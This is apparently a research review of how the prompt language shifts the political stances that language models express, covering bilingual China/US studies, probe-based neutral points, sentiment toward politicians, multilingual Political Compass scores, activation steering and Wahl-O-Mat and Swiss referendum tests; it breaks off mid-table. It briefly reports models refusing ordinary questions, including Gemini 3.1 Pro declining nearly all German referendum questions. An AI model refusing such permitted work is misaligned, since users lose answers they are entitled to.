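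| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | -22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | -27.8 | -10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -5.5 | -13.6 | -18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen-3 | -5.8 | -16.1 | -14.3 | +28.2 |

All four models wrote more favourably about China-related issues in Chinese, and three went from a negative balance to a positive one. The study also concludes that Chinese prompts work against the United States, but the balances fit that conclusion only for the two Chinese models. The American models became more favourable on US-related issues in Chinese. These balances are hard to interpret, though, because the US-related issues include "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S.", and a text in favour of that hardly favours the United States.

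The researchers compared the effect of language with the effect of a model's country of origin. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. If P and Q are the shares of the six labels in English and Chinese, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The result is zero when the shares are identical. It averaged 0.0663 between the two languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered slightly more overall. But language had the larger effect on only 29 of the 60 issues (19 of the 30 related to China and 10 of the 30 related to the US).

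The prompt language had the largest effects on texts about Chinese foreign influence campaigns (0.348), China's handling of COVID-19 (0.229) and Xi Jinping's approach to governance (0.224). The effects were tiny for US economic policy and inflation (0.011 each) and for gun violence (0.023), which are closer to ordinary left-right disputes. Even on gun violence, a text that criticises the American approach could come from either side. The study therefore provides strong evidence that these models' stances on China depend on the prompt language, but little evidence about whether their left-right leaning does.

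Some of the divergence comes from refusals, which count as one of the six labels. On Chinese foreign surveillance, the models refused 3 per cent of the English requests and 19 per cent of the Chinese ones. Nearly all of these refusals came from the two Chinese models.

### When the grader is better at one language

Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's English texts and 30 per cent of its Chinese texts are critical of an issue. The grader correctly labels 90 per cent of the critical texts in English but only 70 per cent in Chinese, and labels the ones it misses neutral. It will report 27 per cent critical texts in English and 21 per cent in Chinese, a six-point gap even though the true shares are equal.

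To choose a grader, *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* compared six candidates with human labels on 250 English and 250 Chinese texts. The table gives their macro F1 scores. For each label, F1 combines how often the grader is right when it assigns the label with how often it assigns the label when it should. The macro score averages F1 over all labels, and a perfect score is 1. The three-label columns merge the scale into favourable, neutral and unfavourable.

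| Grader | Six labels, English | Six labels, Chinese | Three labels, English | Three labels, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.809 | 0.755 | 0.887 | 0.855 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.751 | 0.669 | 0.901 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3 | 0.708 | 0.764 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 0.643 | 0.654 | 0.717 | 0.819 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.766 | 0.741 |

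With only three labels, Grok 3 mini did best in English but worst in Chinese, so a researcher who tested only in English could have picked the wrong model for Chinese texts. The two Chinese models, Qwen3 and Ernie, did better in Chinese, while Grok and both Mistral models did better in English. There were so few test texts that the margins of error are wide, and even Grok's drop from 0.901 in English to 0.708 in Chinese lies within them. The human coders agreed with one another about equally well in both languages, so the Chinese texts were probably no harder to judge.

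Gemini was the sensible choice, but nearly equal F1 scores do not show that it applied the same standard in each language. A grader could make the same number of mistakes in each language and still err towards "favourable" in one and "unfavourable" in the other. The human labels could also differ, because a separate pair of coders worked on each language, and agreement within each pair doesn't show that both pairs applied "neutral" in the same way. A third person settled disagreements in both languages, which helps make the labels more consistent.

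Grading errors are unlikely to account for the main result. Qwen-3's balance rose by 42.5 points on China-related issues and fell by 10.3 on US-related ones. If Gemini's scores were simply too high in Chinese, the balance would have risen on both. To produce this result, the errors would have to be very large and depend on the country as well as the language.

A grader's political leaning is separate from its skill in a language. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to measure partisanship in more than 400,000 episodes of American television news. They replicated their results with four additional models of differing political leanings. The replication is reassuring about graders' politics in English, but it can't show whether the same graders would judge Chinese or Arabic equally well.

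Some researchers avoid the problem by translating all replies into one language before grading them. Alali and colleagues, for example, machine-translated replies into English, then had a language model identify their stance. But if the translation program tends to soften or sharpen texts, that affects the results.

A translated text can also still reveal its original language. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Shrestha (2026) audited 89,253 outputs about occupations in English, French and Chinese. The source language became much harder to identify after translation, and harder again once names were masked, so names still carried clues in the translated texts. If a grader associates Chinese names with certain views, those clues could affect its labels. Shrestha also found only moderate agreement between automated and human ratings, on a subject less contentious than party politics.

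### A separate yardstick for every model, language and topic

The main measure in *Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) does not need a grader that understands every language equally well. Wang collected about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics, written in 16 languages by 11 models from five countries. Some passages argue for a position (pro), some argue against it (con), and some are neutral. Each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic forms a cell of about 30 passages.

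The method compares a cell's neutral passages with the pro and con passages from the same cell. A program first turns every passage into an embedding. Wang then trains a linear probe on the pro and con embeddings. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until pro passages tend to score above zero and con passages below it. Wang leaves the neutral passages out of training and scores them afterwards. Their position between the pro and con passages is the cell's "neutral point".

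In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, the best probe of this kind used the activity in one small part of a model to distinguish political classes with 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers also derived directions from English texts and used them to alter the model's internal activity. This shifted its answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, although unusable answers became more common in the last four. Part of how the model represents politics therefore seems to be shared, at least among these five languages.

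A simplified version of Wang's measure shows what separate probes achieve. Let p, c and n be the average embeddings of a cell's pro, con and neutral passages. The position of the neutral passages along the line from con to pro is

t = (n − c)·(p − c) / (p − c)·(p − c)

A t of 0 puts them level with the con passages, 1 level with the pro passages, and 0.5 halfway between. If writing in German adds the same vector to every embedding, that vector cancels in n − c and in p − c, so t does not change. Using a separate probe for each cell therefore prevents this shift from being counted as a political difference, which can happen with a shared classifier.

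Wang then divided the variation in the neutral points among its possible sources and found that the prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variance as the choice of model did. Variance is in squared units, so the typical shift from changing the language was about 2.2 times (√5) the shift from changing the model. The fivefold ratio does not show how large either shift was, because it would be the same if language explained 50 per cent of the variance and the model 10 per cent, or 5 per cent and 1 per cent.

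In the questionnaire study *AI Bias*, too, answers from four models to 260 World Values Survey items clustered more by language than by model. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, by contrast, the average language effect was only about 1.2 times the effect of a model's origin. This ratio is loosely comparable to Wang's, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, like variance, grows roughly with the square of a small difference. The gap between the ratios is not surprising, because Wang compared 16 languages while the bilingual study compared two, and the bilingual study's issues and models came from two rival countries, which probably made differences between the models larger.

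The neutral points in Wang's study also followed a similar pattern across models. Each model has a profile of 224 neutral points, one for each combination of language and topic. When Wang predicted each profile from the average of the other ten models, the mean correlation was 0.61, or about 37 per cent of the variance. This helps to answer the worry that the cells are too small. If a cell's 30 or so passages are divided equally, its probe is trained on about 20 examples, while an embedding normally contains hundreds of numbers. With that many numbers, a linear probe can separate almost any 20 examples, even when the separation means nothing. But such accidents should not recur in the same language and topic across models, so something systematic lies behind the correlation, either in the passages or in how the embedding program represents them.

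The neutral point can move even if the neutral passages stay the same, because the pro and con passages set the scale. For example, if a model's con passages are at -1 on a true scale of opinion, its neutral passages at 0 and its pro passages at +1, the neutral point is 0.5. If the model writes more forceful pro passages in another language, at +2, and changes nothing else, the neutral point falls to one third and the neutral passages appear to favour the con side. The error can also hide a real change. If the neutral passages had also moved, to +0.5, the neutral point would have stayed at 0.5.

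The force of a model's wording plausibly varies with the language. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, reports a study in which the Arabic replies of Claude, Anthropic's model, stood out for their politeness and warmth. If each language has its own conventions for arguing a case, all 11 models could have learned them from similar texts. The correlation of 0.61 would then reflect those conventions, so it cannot show whether the explanation is political or stylistic.

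Wang's second analysis compared pro and con passages in pairs to check whether the models had treated both sides even-handedly, and graded 14.5 per cent of the pairs as asymmetric. These pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance went in the same direction for every model. Most pairs were graded as balanced, which counts against the objection. But a pair in which one side gets the stronger passage would move a neutral point, and pairs graded as balanced may still contain small differences that add up across a language.

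Wang describes the shifting neutral point and the uneven pairs as separate components of bias. The study's abstract mentions no control for the strength of the wording, so the objection remains unresolved. Refitting the probes on only the pairs graded as balanced would test it. If language still explained about five times as much variance as the model did, differences in strength would be a much less likely cause.

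Even a real shift in the neutral point is a change in stance, but not necessarily in political leaning, because moving towards "pro" means moving left on some topics and right on others. To test for a change in leaning, a researcher would have to label the "pro" side of each topic as left or right and check whether the shifts in a language mostly go in the same political direction.

### Sentiment towards politicians' names

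Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, argue that a language model used as a grader may add its own bias to the bias under study, so they measured the grader's bias itself. Target-oriented sentiment classification means judging whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative about a particular person. For example, the answer for "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should be the same whoever X is.

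The researchers inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and had seven models judge the resulting sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. This produced 593,550 judgments for each combination of model and language, or nearly 25 million in all. They used professional translations for French and Spanish, and machine translations checked by native speakers for Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

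Their measure of inconsistency is the average entropy of the labels. If pₖ is the share of names that receive label k in one sentence, the entropy of that sentence is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero if every name receives the same label and rises as the labels spread out. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between positive and neutral gives an entropy of 1. All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency. Entropy does not show which names a model rates more positively, so the researchers also compared average sentiment across party families. They measured sentiment relative to the overall average for each language or model, so a model that is more negative about everyone in Russian does not look biased for that reason.

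In all six languages, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than to those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. To check that politics was the cause, the researchers replaced each politician with an invented name that suggested the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the bias disappeared, but some remained because the models labelled women's names slightly more positively and Russian and other non-Western names more negatively.

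Larger models had stronger biases and judged more consistently across languages. The version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave more similar labels across languages than the version with 7 billion. In Arabic, the small version of Llama 3 showed no significant bias against far-right politicians, while the large version did. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use, gave more similar labels across languages than the Qwen models. It also had stronger biases than the other models in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Elbouanani and colleagues point out that much of Aya Expanse's training data consists of translations from languages such as English, which may have spread the same biases to every language.

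These results suggest that the models lean the same way in each language, but more strongly in some than in others. The difference in strength could reflect how well a model recognises names and understands the language, rather than its politics. Western media mention most of these politicians often, but a small model may not recognise their names in Arabic or Chinese script. An unrecognised name works like an invented one, and invented names removed most of the bias. Poor comprehension would also reduce the measured bias, since a model that labels a fifth of its Arabic sentences at random will show a fifth less difference between left and right. A larger model recognises more names and makes fewer mistakes, so its judgments could become more alike across languages even if its underlying preferences were the same as a small model's. To separate recognition from preference, researchers could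 ask each model, in each language, which party each politician belongs to, and then compare results only for the names it gets right.

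## The Political Compass in dozens of languages

Researchers have given models the Political Compass test in dozens of languages and compared the scores. The largest of these studies disagree on whether models lean furthest left in English, and on whether political leaning varies more across languages in larger models or smaller ones.

### How the studies were set up

*Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) tested the 15 most used multilingual models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries and also assigned the models nationalities. The prompt language strongly influenced the ideology a model displayed. According to *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), the language often mattered more than the assigned nationality. Telling a model in English to answer as a Turk may therefore give a different result from asking it in Turkish.

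*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) covered five languages that most tests leave out: Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. The table compares these two studies with three mentioned earlier.

| Study | Models | Languages | Statements | Other variation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helwe and colleagues | 15 multilingual models | Official languages of 50 countries | Human translations | Assigned nationality |
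| *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* | 7 open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3, Aya Expanse) | 14 | Official translations | 11 wordings of the instruction |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum* | 8 open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3) | 14 | Native-language versions | 300 sampled set-ups per condition |
| Nadeem and colleagues, *Bias Beyond Borders* | Scores by language apparently from one DeepSeek model | 32 | Human translations from Helwe and colleagues | A fixed instruction in each language |
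| Nadeem, Dras and Naseem | 13 models | 5, plus English | Translations by native speakers | 5 wordings of the instruction |

*Multilingual Political Views* uses 11 paraphrases of the instruction, for example changing "What is your opinion" to "Give your verdict", but keeps the statements the same. The paraphrases therefore cannot show whether translating the statements differently would change the scores.

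*Navigating the digital spectrum* gives the clearest estimate of how far language moves a score. Each of its 300 set-ups combined a language with an instruction, an answer format, an order of options and other factors, and the researchers estimated the effect of each factor. Language typically shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points from the average of all 14 languages, so the gap between the two most distant languages is larger. If the shifts follow a bell curve, this gap should be about 3.4 times the typical shift, or 1.7 to 2.7 points. The shifts did not depend in any simple way on how widely used a language is. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the scores about as much as French or German.

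Telling a model to adopt an ideology had a far larger effect. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored -2.73 on the economic axis by default, -7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

Chance can also move scores a lot. The same study calculated that if a model answered at random, its scores would have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. So if a model barely understands the questions, a two-point gap between two languages on a single run could easily be due to chance.

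### Is English the furthest left?

*Multilingual Political Views* concludes that all seven models were most left-libertarian in English, but its detailed results support a slightly weaker claim. Nearly every model leaned left-libertarian in English, and English was "among the most extreme" languages in the largest versions of Aya Expanse and Qwen 3. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were the main exceptions to the general pattern. In Turkish, the small version of Aya Expanse was well inside the authoritarian-right quadrant.

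As with the sentiment towards politicians' names, poor comprehension could explain part of this. Suppose that a model guesses on a share g of the statements and gives left-wing answers to a share L of the rest. If half of its guesses happen to be left-wing, the observed share of left-wing answers is

observed share = g/2 + (1 − g)·L

If L is 70 per cent, a model that guesses on a tenth of the statements in English will give left-wing answers to 68 per cent of them. If it guesses on half of them in Slovenian, it will give 60 per cent, although its leaning is the same in both languages.

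This explanation fits Llama 3.1, whose large version was among the most centrist in Turkish and Slovenian, two languages outside the eight that the model officially supports. It fits Aya Expanse less well, because that model supports Turkish and because guessing should pull scores towards the centre, not into the authoritarian right.

However, a habit of choosing a particular option could do that. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculated that a model that always picked the first option would score about 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social one, well towards the authoritarian end. That study reversed the order of the options in some runs to offset such habits. *Multilingual Political Views* listed the options in a fixed order. Its researchers checked that no model always gave the same answer, but a model could still have favoured one option.

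*Bias Beyond Borders* appears to contradict the claim about English. Nadeem and colleagues published an average score for each of 32 languages, and read negative scores as left or libertarian and positive ones as right or authoritarian. Their table does not name the model, but the accompanying text discusses a version of DeepSeek with about 7 billion parameters. These are the scores for 13 of the languages after applying a correction method discussed below.

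| Prompt language | Average score | 95% interval | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | -2.49 | -3.35 to -1.59 | -0.78 |
| Persian | -2.17 | -3.00 to -1.30 | -0.68 |
| Arabic | -1.55 | -2.43 to -0.60 | -0.52 |
| Polish | -1.31 | -2.20 to -0.36 | -0.47 |
| Turkish | -1.13 | -2.09 to -0.14 | -0.38 |
| English | -1.10 | -2.07 to -0.04 | -0.37 |
| German | -0.71 | -1.58 to 0.16 | -0.24 |
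| French | -0.15 | -1.11 to 0.79 | -0.06 |
| Spanish | -0.03 | -0.97 to 0.86 | -0.01 |
| Amharic | 1.18 | 0.12 to 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Northern Sotho | 1.22 | 0.57 to 1.85 | 0.40 |
| Tsonga | 1.82 | 1.23 to 2.39 | 0.61 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 1.88 to 3.32 | 0.90 |

English comes sixth from the left. Persian, Polish and Turkish, three of the four exceptions in the other study, all score lower than English here. But if we treat the intervals as independent, the difference between English and Persian is within the margin of error, and the difference between English and Portuguese is barely outside it. For 18 of the 32 languages, including German, French and Spanish, the interval contains zero.

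It is also doubtful whether these numbers measure a political leaning. Each is an average over all 62 statements, which pools the two axes, so it is not a Compass coordinate. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem give the full scoring formula, in which a response gets a plus sign if it agrees with the statement and a minus sign if it disagrees. A negative average indicates a left or libertarian leaning only if the researchers reversed the sign wherever agreement is the left-wing or libertarian answer, and the formula does not include that step.

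Without that step, the average mostly measures how readily a model agrees. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, agreement moves the score one way on nine of the 18 economic statements and the other way on the other nine. A model that gave the furthest-left answer to all 18 would strongly agree with half and strongly disagree with half, so its average would be about zero. A model that gave the furthest-right answers would also average about zero.

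The four narrowest intervals belong to Tsonga, Northern Sotho, Zulu and Xhosa, which all have positive averages, so scores in these languages varied least from one statement to the next. This would also happen if a small model that could barely process the language responded to most statements with mild agreement. Rescoring the same responses with the Compass's own weights would show how much the ranking changes. Until someone does that, the table is weak evidence that responses in Portuguese or Persian are further left than those in English, or that responses in Amharic and Northern Sotho are on the right.

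The Pakistani study partly supports the claim about English. Of the four models for which it reports English scores, three were furthest left economically in English, though Mistral was only 0.13 points further left in English than in Pashto. The exception was GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, which scored 0.75 in English and -2.38 in Balochi.

A second table in the same study gives GPT-4-turbo's economic score in Balochi as 2.88, which differs from the first table by 5.26 points. That difference is as large as the model's widest gap between any two languages, and the study does not explain it. The study also lists identical classifier results for GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek in Balochi, which suggests a copying error.

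Even if the tables agreed, the scores would be hard to interpret. The larger table covers 13 models in five languages, and every score in it lies within two standard deviations of zero by the random-answer calculation above, so random answers could plausibly have produced any one of them. The classifier that turned responses into scores was also less certain in some languages. For Mistral, it had low confidence in 13 of 62 English responses and 36 of 62 Sindhi ones. The study's conclusion that models become more authoritarian in Pakistani languages may be right, but these figures do not establish it.

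English is therefore often near the left end, but the evidence does not support a general rule that it is the furthest left. The best evidence for such a rule comes from *Multilingual Political Views*, which used the Compass's official statements and scoring, but 12 of its 14 languages are European. There are exceptions even among European languages. Bard scored furthest left in German in 2023, and ChatGPT was further left in Spanish than in English in tests by Yuksel and colleagues.

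### Are larger models more stable?

Helwe and colleagues found that smaller models tend to have a more stable ideology, one that changes less when the prompt changes. *Multilingual Political Views* found that larger models mostly varied less across languages, and Nadeem, Dras and Naseem also describe larger models as more consistent. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "stable" has several meanings.

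Stability can refer to how close together a model's results in different languages fall on the compass. In *Multilingual Political Views*, the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse were scattered over several quadrants, while nearly all of those for the 32-billion-parameter version formed a tight cluster on the libertarian left. By this measure, the larger model is more stable.

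Another measure of stability is the number of language pairs in which a model's positions differ significantly. On the social axis, the small version of Aya Expanse differed in 28 of the 91 pairs formed by 14 languages, and the large version in 53. For Qwen 3, the count rose from 16 with 8 billion parameters to 43 with 32 billion, though the middle-sized version had 49. By this measure, the larger models are less stable.

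Both results can be true of the same model. The researchers compared the 11 scores in one language with the 11 in another, using a test that considers only their order. A large model might score between -3.1 and -2.9 in English and between -2.7 and -2.5 in French, depending on the instruction. The gap is only 0.4 points, but the difference is significant because the scores do not overlap. A small model might score between -3 and 1 in English and between -1 and 3 in French. That gap is five times as large, but it may not be significant because the scores overlap.

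*Multilingual Political Views* suggests that larger models develop more finely differentiated ideologies across languages. A simpler explanation is that larger models answer more consistently when the instructions vary, which makes small differences between languages easier to detect.

A third meaning is staying in the same quadrant. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem write that GPT-4's positions stayed relatively stable, while those of the smaller GPT-3.5 moved between quadrants more. In their larger table, GPT-3.5 appears in three quadrants across the five Pakistani languages and GPT-4 in only two. But GPT-4's economic scores span 3.38 points, and GPT-3.5's only 1.51. GPT-3.5 changed quadrant more often because its scores were closer to the lines between quadrants, so small changes could cross them.

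A model can also be stable because its answers don't depend on what the statements say. *Navigating the digital spectrum* measured the share of a model's preferred answers that pointed towards the libertarian left, which would be 0.50 by chance. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.50 on both axes. It came out near the centre even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79 per cent of the economic statements, because its answers had no consistent direction and cancelled out.

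Such a model will have almost the same score in every language and under every nationality. This could explain why Helwe and colleagues found smaller models more stable, although they tested a different set of models. Some small models may also have a real leaning that holds steady. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by checking whether each model answers each statement the same way across languages, and whether its answers change when the options are reordered.

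The same problem affects the finding that larger models are further left. *Multilingual Political Views* reports this for all three model families, although some languages, especially Turkish, did not follow the trend. *Navigating the digital spectrum* also tested three of its models, the versions of Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. From smallest to largest, they gave economically left-wing answers 59%, 65% and 67% of the time, and libertarian answers 60%, 64% and 69% of the time.

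By the formula for guessing, the smallest of the three models could have the same economic leaning as the largest (L = 0.67) and guess on about 47 per cent of the statements. The largest may guess on some too, so these figures cannot separate a stronger leaning from a better understanding of the questions. Missing answers also complicate the comparison, because the small version of Llama 3.1 gave unusable answers 27 per cent of the time in Spanish and 29.3 per cent in Russian, compared with 0.2 and 9.9 per cent for the large version.

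### Changing the leaning from inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It can help show whether a model represents left and right the same way in different languages.

*Multilingual Political Views* applied it to the small version of Llama 3.1. The researchers ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts through the model and trained a linear probe on each of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They selected the 256 heads that best distinguished the two groups, a quarter of the total. For each head, they subtracted the average output for one group from the average for the other and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a political direction v. While the model answered the Compass, they changed each selected head's output:

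new output = old output + α·σ·v

Here σ is how much the head's output normally varies along v, and α sets the strength of the push.

In English, this moved the scores in the intended direction with all 11 instructions. These English-derived directions also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model uses partly the same internal scale of left and right in other languages. It could still have a different position on that scale in each language, so the result is compatible with both a shared leaning and separate ones.

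The number of unusable answers also rose, sometimes steeply. At a strength of 25, a push towards the liberal side raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, but only from 0 to 1.4 in English. A push towards the conservative side raised the number in Romanian from 2.9 to 25.6. When so many answers are missing, the direction of a shift is more informative than its size.

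Nadeem and colleagues used a method called Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering to reduce political bias. Earlier steering methods assumed that a political direction found in one language means the same in another. The new method first rotates each language's activations to line up as closely as possible with the English ones. It then averages the difference between neutral and biased activations across languages and uses this single direction to push the model towards neutrality.

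The push is stronger when the model is more certain of its next word. If the model assigns probabilities pₖ to K possible continuations, its uncertainty u and the strength of the push γ are

u = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

γ = γₘₐₓ(1 − u)

The push has its full strength when the model is completely certain of the next word (u = 0) and disappears when all continuations are equally likely (u = 1). Scaling the push this way assumes that confidence about the next word reflects political commitment, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold for ambiguous prompts.

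The intervals excluded zero in 14 languages before steering and in seven afterwards. In those 14 languages, the average score moved 60 to 69 per cent of the way to zero. The gap between Portuguese and Zulu fell from 5.11 points to 1.69, roughly in proportion to the scores themselves. Nadeem and colleagues see the smaller differences between languages as a sign of greater consistency, but the order of the languages hardly changed, and the differences shrank mostly because scores moved closer to zero in every language.

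The responses may also have become vaguer instead of more balanced. The English interval narrowed by nearly half, which means the scores for individual statements moved closer together. Milder opinions would have this effect, but so would unclear responses, because the score depends on how confident the classifier is. The study's automatic quality measure checks length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, but not whether a response still takes a clear position.

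## Voting advice statements and Swiss referendums

The Political Compass is mostly about general principles, and a model can endorse a principle without backing any particular law. Voting advice applications cover measures that a parliament could adopt. The Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 federal election, for instance, included statements on whether all motorways should have a speed limit and whether the minimum wage should rise to 15 euros by 2026. The parties responded to the same 38 statements, so researchers can compare a model's answers directly with theirs.

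The statements are new for each election. Academics, civic educators and young voters help write them, according to *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026), a notice from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, which publishes the Wahl-O-Mat. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) describes a similar process for Switzerland's Smartvote, in which outside experts and selected users check the draft.

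Each voting advice questionnaire is tied to one country and one year. A statement about Germany's "debt brake" still concerns German politics after translation into English, and a model may know less about that debate in English. Agreeing also has no fixed political direction. Eleven of the 38 statements in 2025 were about whether Germany should continue an existing policy, so agreeing sometimes meant favoring the status quo.

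### German and English on the Wahl-O-Mat

Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five open models, all since superseded, on the Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European election. To get one-word answers, they put "My opinion in one word:" at the start of the model's reply. The largest Llama 3 model's agreement with the Greens was 88.2 per cent in German and 86.8 per cent in English, and its agreement with the far-right AfD was 21.1 and 17.1 per cent. The small Llama 2 model gave neutral answers to almost every statement in English, and the Wahl-O-Mat could not match it to any party.

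*Large Means Left*, whose authors include the same three researchers, tested seven open models on the 2025 federal election. The table shows the models' average agreement with the five main parties in parliament.

| Party | German, % | English, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 68.0 | 67.3 | -0.7 |
| Greens (centre-left) | 67.1 | 66.4 | -0.7 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 66.7 | 65.2 | -1.5 |
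| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 47.2 | 43.4 | -3.8 |
| AfD (far right) | 38.9 | 36.3 | -2.6 |

The parties rank in the same order in both languages, but the gap between Die Linke and the CDU/CSU grows from 20.8 points in German to 23.9 in English. It widens because agreement with the right falls further in English, not because agreement with the left-wing parties rises.

The study also calculates a single left-right score for each model. If a is the model's agreement with a party and p is that party's position, then

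score = Σ p·a / Σ a

The positions follow the seating in parliament: -1 for Die Linke, -0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. Agreement with the Greens therefore counts as centrist, which understates how far left a pro-Green model is. On average, the models were 13.5 per cent left of centre in German and 15.0 per cent in English.

The study's table of agreement scores gives little support for its conclusion that translation into English tends to amplify the bias. All seven models were left of centre in both languages. When their scores are recalculated from the table, four are further left in English, by 2.0 to 6.8 points, and three are further left in German, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. The average shift of 1.5 points towards the left in English is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to which seven models the researchers chose.

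Neutral answers can also shift these scores. The Wahl-O-Mat codes "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2. If a and b are the answers of a model and a party to one of N statements, then

agreement = (1/N) Σ (1 − |a − b|/2)

A neutral answer earns at least half a point with every party, which raises low scores and lowers high ones. The American model s1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Its agreement with the AfD was 36.8 per cent in German and 27.6 per cent in English, a difference of 3.5 points out of 38. Changing seven answers from disagreeing with the AfD to neutral would produce that difference, without the model adopting any AfD position. *Large Means Left* interprets the neutral answers as a sign of a political preference that depends on the language, but the scoring rule could produce the same pattern without any such preference.

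The rule also shows that the study's count of more than 20 neutral German answers is wrong for the larger Llama 3 model. If the model had given 21 neutral answers, its agreement with every party would be at least 27.6 per cent, but the study reports 26.3 per cent agreement with the AfD.

It is also unclear which language makes models more neutral. Rettenberger and colleagues found more neutral answers in English, while *Large Means Left* found more in German, although both studies tested several of the same models. The studies used different statements and instructions. In *Large Means Left*, the English prompt included the order "Never explain yourself!", which the German prompt lacked.

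### Another scoring rule, and newer models

Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, used the same 38 statements but counted only exact matches between a model and a party. They posed each statement 100 times in each language. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek both agreed more often with all six parties compared when prompted in German. GPT-3.5's agreement rose from 58 to 84 per cent with the Greens and from 11 to 26 per cent with the AfD.

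A move to the left or right should bring a model closer to some parties and further from others, so it would not explain higher agreement with all the parties in German. A more likely explanation is that the models gave neutral answers more often in English. Neutral answers match few party positions and earn no half points under this rule. GPT-3.5's English agreement with the Greens and the AfD adds up to only 69 per cent, so its answer matched neither party on at least 31 per cent of the statements. Kurtulus and Kruspe suggest instead that German wording draws the models towards German debate, and therefore towards all the parties at once.

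The gap between the Greens and the AfD is more informative than either score alone. It was wider in German for both GPT-3.5 (58 points compared with 47) and DeepSeek (37 compared with 28). The average shift in *Large Means Left* was in the opposite direction, although the DeepSeek model in that study also leaned further left in German.

A newspaper test in 2026 suggests that most current models still lean left on the Wahl-O-Mat. According to Népszava's *Balra húznak az AI-modellek* (2026), the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* put the 38 statements for the state election in Saxony-Anhalt to 19 models, six times each. Among the larger parties, eighteen of the models were closest to the Greens, the SPD and Die Linke. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, had 86.8 per cent agreement with the Greens and 34.2 per cent with the AfD. The exception was xAI's Grok 4.5, which had 82.4 per cent agreement with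 the economically liberal FDP and 81.1 per cent with the CDU. Népszava reports no comparison between languages, so the evidence on language still comes from older models.

### Forty-eight referendums in four languages

Before their retraining experiment, Weeber and colleagues tested 15 models on voting statements in five languages. The Swiss government publishes the same voting material in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which allows a different comparison. Barmettler gave nine leading models from early 2026 the official booklets for 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to vote yes or no.

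Each model received every vote in all four languages and, where the booklet allowed, at three lengths: a short summary, the summary with background, and the full text with arguments for and against. The main results use the short summary. Only the title and date of the vote were always in German.

The official language versions seem close to one another. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) applied a stance classifier to the material for four votes held in September 2022 and found similar patterns in German, French and Italian. The French and Italian texts on two pension reforms looked slightly more balanced, but this may be because the classifier was trained mostly on German examples and its predictions were less certain in the other languages.

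The table shows how often each model voted yes in each language, and how often it gave the same answer in every language it answered in. Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing because it refused to answer 98 per cent of the German questions.

| Model | Yes in German, % | Yes in French, % | Yes in Italian, % | Yes in Romansh, % | Same answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 97.9 |
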